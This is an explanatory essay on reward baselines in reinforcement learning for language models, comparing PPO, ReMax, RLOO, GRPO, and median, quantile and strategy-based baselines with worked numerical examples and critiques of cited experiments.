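We can treat a language model's complete answer as one action. An established method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the average reward with a second network that can be as large as the model itself. Li and colleagues calculated that removing this network would reduce the memory needed to train a seven-billion-parameter model by about 46 per cent.

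ReMax uses the reward of a greedy answer as the baseline. The model writes one answer by sampling tokens at random and a second, greedy answer by always choosing the most probable next token. The sampled answer's credit is its reward minus the greedy answer's reward. Researchers had already used this baseline in image captioning under the name "self-critical training". The greedy answer doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the baseline's contribution to the training gradient averages to zero.

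The greedy answer's reward only approximates the mode of the reward distribution, although Li and colleagues describe it as the mode. Suppose a model starts its answer with "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. After "yes", it gives one of two explanations, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. After "no", it always gives the same explanation. The greedy answer is "yes" with the first explanation, which has probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, but the "no" answer is more likely, at 0.4. If only the greedy answer is correct, its reward is 1, but the most common reward is 0, with probability 0.67.

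Even the most likely complete answer may not receive the most common reward, just as the commuter's most likely way of travelling didn't lead to the most likely arrival time.

In Li and colleagues' 2023 experiment, with GPT-4 as the judge, the ReMax model's answers won 81.4 per cent of comparisons with those of the model before this training, and the PPO model's answers won 78.3 per cent. ReMax was also about 1.6 times as fast. A greedy baseline could therefore work at that scale, but because the two methods differ in more than their baselines, the result doesn't show that a greedy answer is a better baseline than an average.

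Li and colleagues also compare the two baselines in theory, for a choice between two answers with positive rewards. If the rewards are 3 and 1, a greedy baseline makes the updates less noisy than no baseline as long as the better answer has a probability below 0.75. With the average, the limit is about 0.83. Their formulas also imply that the average is always less noisy than the greedy baseline in this setting, because the noise depends on how far a baseline is from the best one. If the more likely answer has probability m, this distance is m times the difference in rewards for the greedy baseline and 2m − 1 times the difference for the average. This comparison assumes that we know the average exactly.

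In practice, we can estimate the average reward by sampling several answers to the same question. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes ReMax as very similar to RLOO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sums up the idea of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as "the group is the baseline". GRPO includes the answer's own reward in the average.

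Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, and two are right. The group's average reward is 2/8 = 0.25.

| Baseline | Credit for a right answer | Credit for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group average (GRPO, before rescaling) | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average of the other seven (RLOO) | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Greedy answer is wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Greedy answer is right | 0 | −1 |

Six of the eight answers are wrong, so the modal baseline gives the same credits as a wrong greedy answer. If the greedy answer is right, the model learns only from its six mistakes. In the earlier example with one parameter, the greedy baseline pushes the parameter by a total of 1.5 whether the greedy answer is right or wrong. The group average gives the same total, with 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 from the right answers and 6 × 0.25 × 0.25 from the wrong ones. The totals match because the share of right answers in this group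 equals the model's true success rate, which won't be the case for most groups.

The proof doesn't strictly cover GRPO's group average, because that average includes the reward of the answer we are scoring. The error is harmless because including the answer only shrinks its credit, as we saw when discussing weights. With eight answers, GRPO's credits are 7/8 of RLOO's. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that a larger step size makes up the difference.

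*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the group-average baseline with no baseline and with the ideal baseline, the true expected reward. It proves that the group average has an "oracle property", meaning that it performs as well as the ideal baseline in the long run, and derives a rule for choosing the number of answers.

### Changes that the proof does not cover

GRPO also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group with two right answers, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so the credits become +1.73 and −0.58. With four right answers, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the credits would change from ±0.5 to ±1.

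Dividing by the spread changes how much each question counts, which subtracting a baseline does not. The spread is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so the credits for those questions grow the most. If p is the probability of a right answer and we knew the spread exactly, training would increase 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. Raising the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent would then count about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. This may be a useful priority, but it differs from maximising the average number of right answers.

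GRPO and PPO also use clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model. Clipping stops a positive credit from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by, say, 20 per cent, and stops a negative credit from lowering it further once it has fallen by a set amount. Because the sign of the credit determines which limit applies, a change of baseline that changes the sign can also change the average update.

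Ignoring credits of one sign has an even larger effect. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained only on tokens with zero or positive credit lost variety in their answers faster than models trained with any other method compared. Training only on tokens with zero or negative credit kept the answers varied. With a fixed baseline and no clipping, the average update is the same whatever the baseline's value, but this no longer holds when credits of one sign are discarded.

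### Replacing the group average

Kim uses the median to make the signs of credits more reliable in small groups. Kim samples one extra answer to make the group's size odd, so the median is always one of the rewards. The answer with the median reward gets zero credit, so the program can leave it out of the update. As a control, Kim also tested the average with one extra answer. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved after training.

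| Answers per question | Average | Average, one extra answer | Median, one extra answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

The extra answer alone doesn't explain the improvement, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the median method generated three or four answers in the smallest setting. With eight answers, the average is a better estimate than it is with fewer, and the median has almost no advantage.

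Kim's experiments on harder maths problems also compare the mode with the average, though Kim doesn't describe them that way. A right answer earns 2 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the median reward in an odd-sized group is also the mode. Across three models, using the median instead of the average improved accuracy by 3.1 to 4.6 percentage points with two answers per question and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with eight.

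These experiments don't isolate the effect of the baseline, however, because Kim also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. More than half of the answers in these groups equal the median, so this distance is zero. The formula then divides by a tiny constant, which Kim included only to avoid dividing by zero, and the remaining credits become very large. The improvement could come from this rescaling. A cleaner test would change the baseline and keep the standard deviation.

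Wu and colleagues kept the standard deviation when they replaced the average with a quantile. They usually set K to 0.4, so the baseline switches from 0 to 1 when more than 60 per cent of the answers are right. They added the quantile to four existing training methods and tested each on three maths competitions. Single-answer accuracy improved in ten of the twelve comparisons.

The largest improvement was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where one model's accuracy rose from 39.7 to 48.2 per cent. The chance that at least one of sixteen answers was right barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.6 per cent. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but didn't solve many new ones.

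Wu and colleagues also tested which answers it mattered to give zero credit. When clipping allowed larger increases in probability, ignoring wrong answers on hard questions gave almost the full benefit. When the limit was stricter, ignoring right answers on easy questions mattered more. This fits their explanation that the average baseline can make a model's answers too varied or not varied enough, depending on the other settings.

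They also claim to prove that raising the baseline makes answers more varied after a small update. But a fixed baseline contributes nothing to an update averaged over all possible answers, so it can't affect variety in that way. The differences they observed must come from something else, such as small samples, clipping or the way the quantile depends on the group.

Before any division by the spread, the quantile shrinks updates by an amount that depends on how often the model gets the question right, unlike GRPO's average. Suppose K is 0.5, which puts the switch at one half, and exactly four of the first seven answers in a group of eight are right. The baseline is then 1 if the eighth answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that answer gets zero credit either way. This happens with probability 35/128, or about 27 per cent, for a question the model gets right half the time, but only about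 0.3 per cent for one it gets right a tenth of the time. The average update therefore shrinks by about 27 per cent on the first question and hardly at all on the second, whereas GRPO's average shrinks it by an eighth on both.

*CoRPO* (2025) criticizes GRPO for comparing answers with one another instead of with a standard of correctness. Suppose three wrong answers earn partial marks of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.2, so the last answer gets a credit of +0.3 even though it is wrong. With a pass mark of 1 as the baseline, all three would get negative credit. A fixed pass mark would leave the average update unchanged, but training would no longer reinforce a wrong answer just because the others in a small group were worse.

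*One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) criticizes the group-average baseline for giving equally rewarded answers equal credit, even if the model reached them in different ways. Its method first samples several strategies for a question, then samples answers that follow each one, and adjusts the baseline for each subgroup. Suppose three of four answers using algebra are right, but only one of four using trial and error. With the group average of 0.5 as the baseline, every right answer gets +0.5. If we instead compared each answer with the average for its own strategy, a right answer would get +0.25 for algebra and +0.75 for trial and error. This would help the model get better at each strategy, but give it no credit for choosing algebra, the strategy that works more often.
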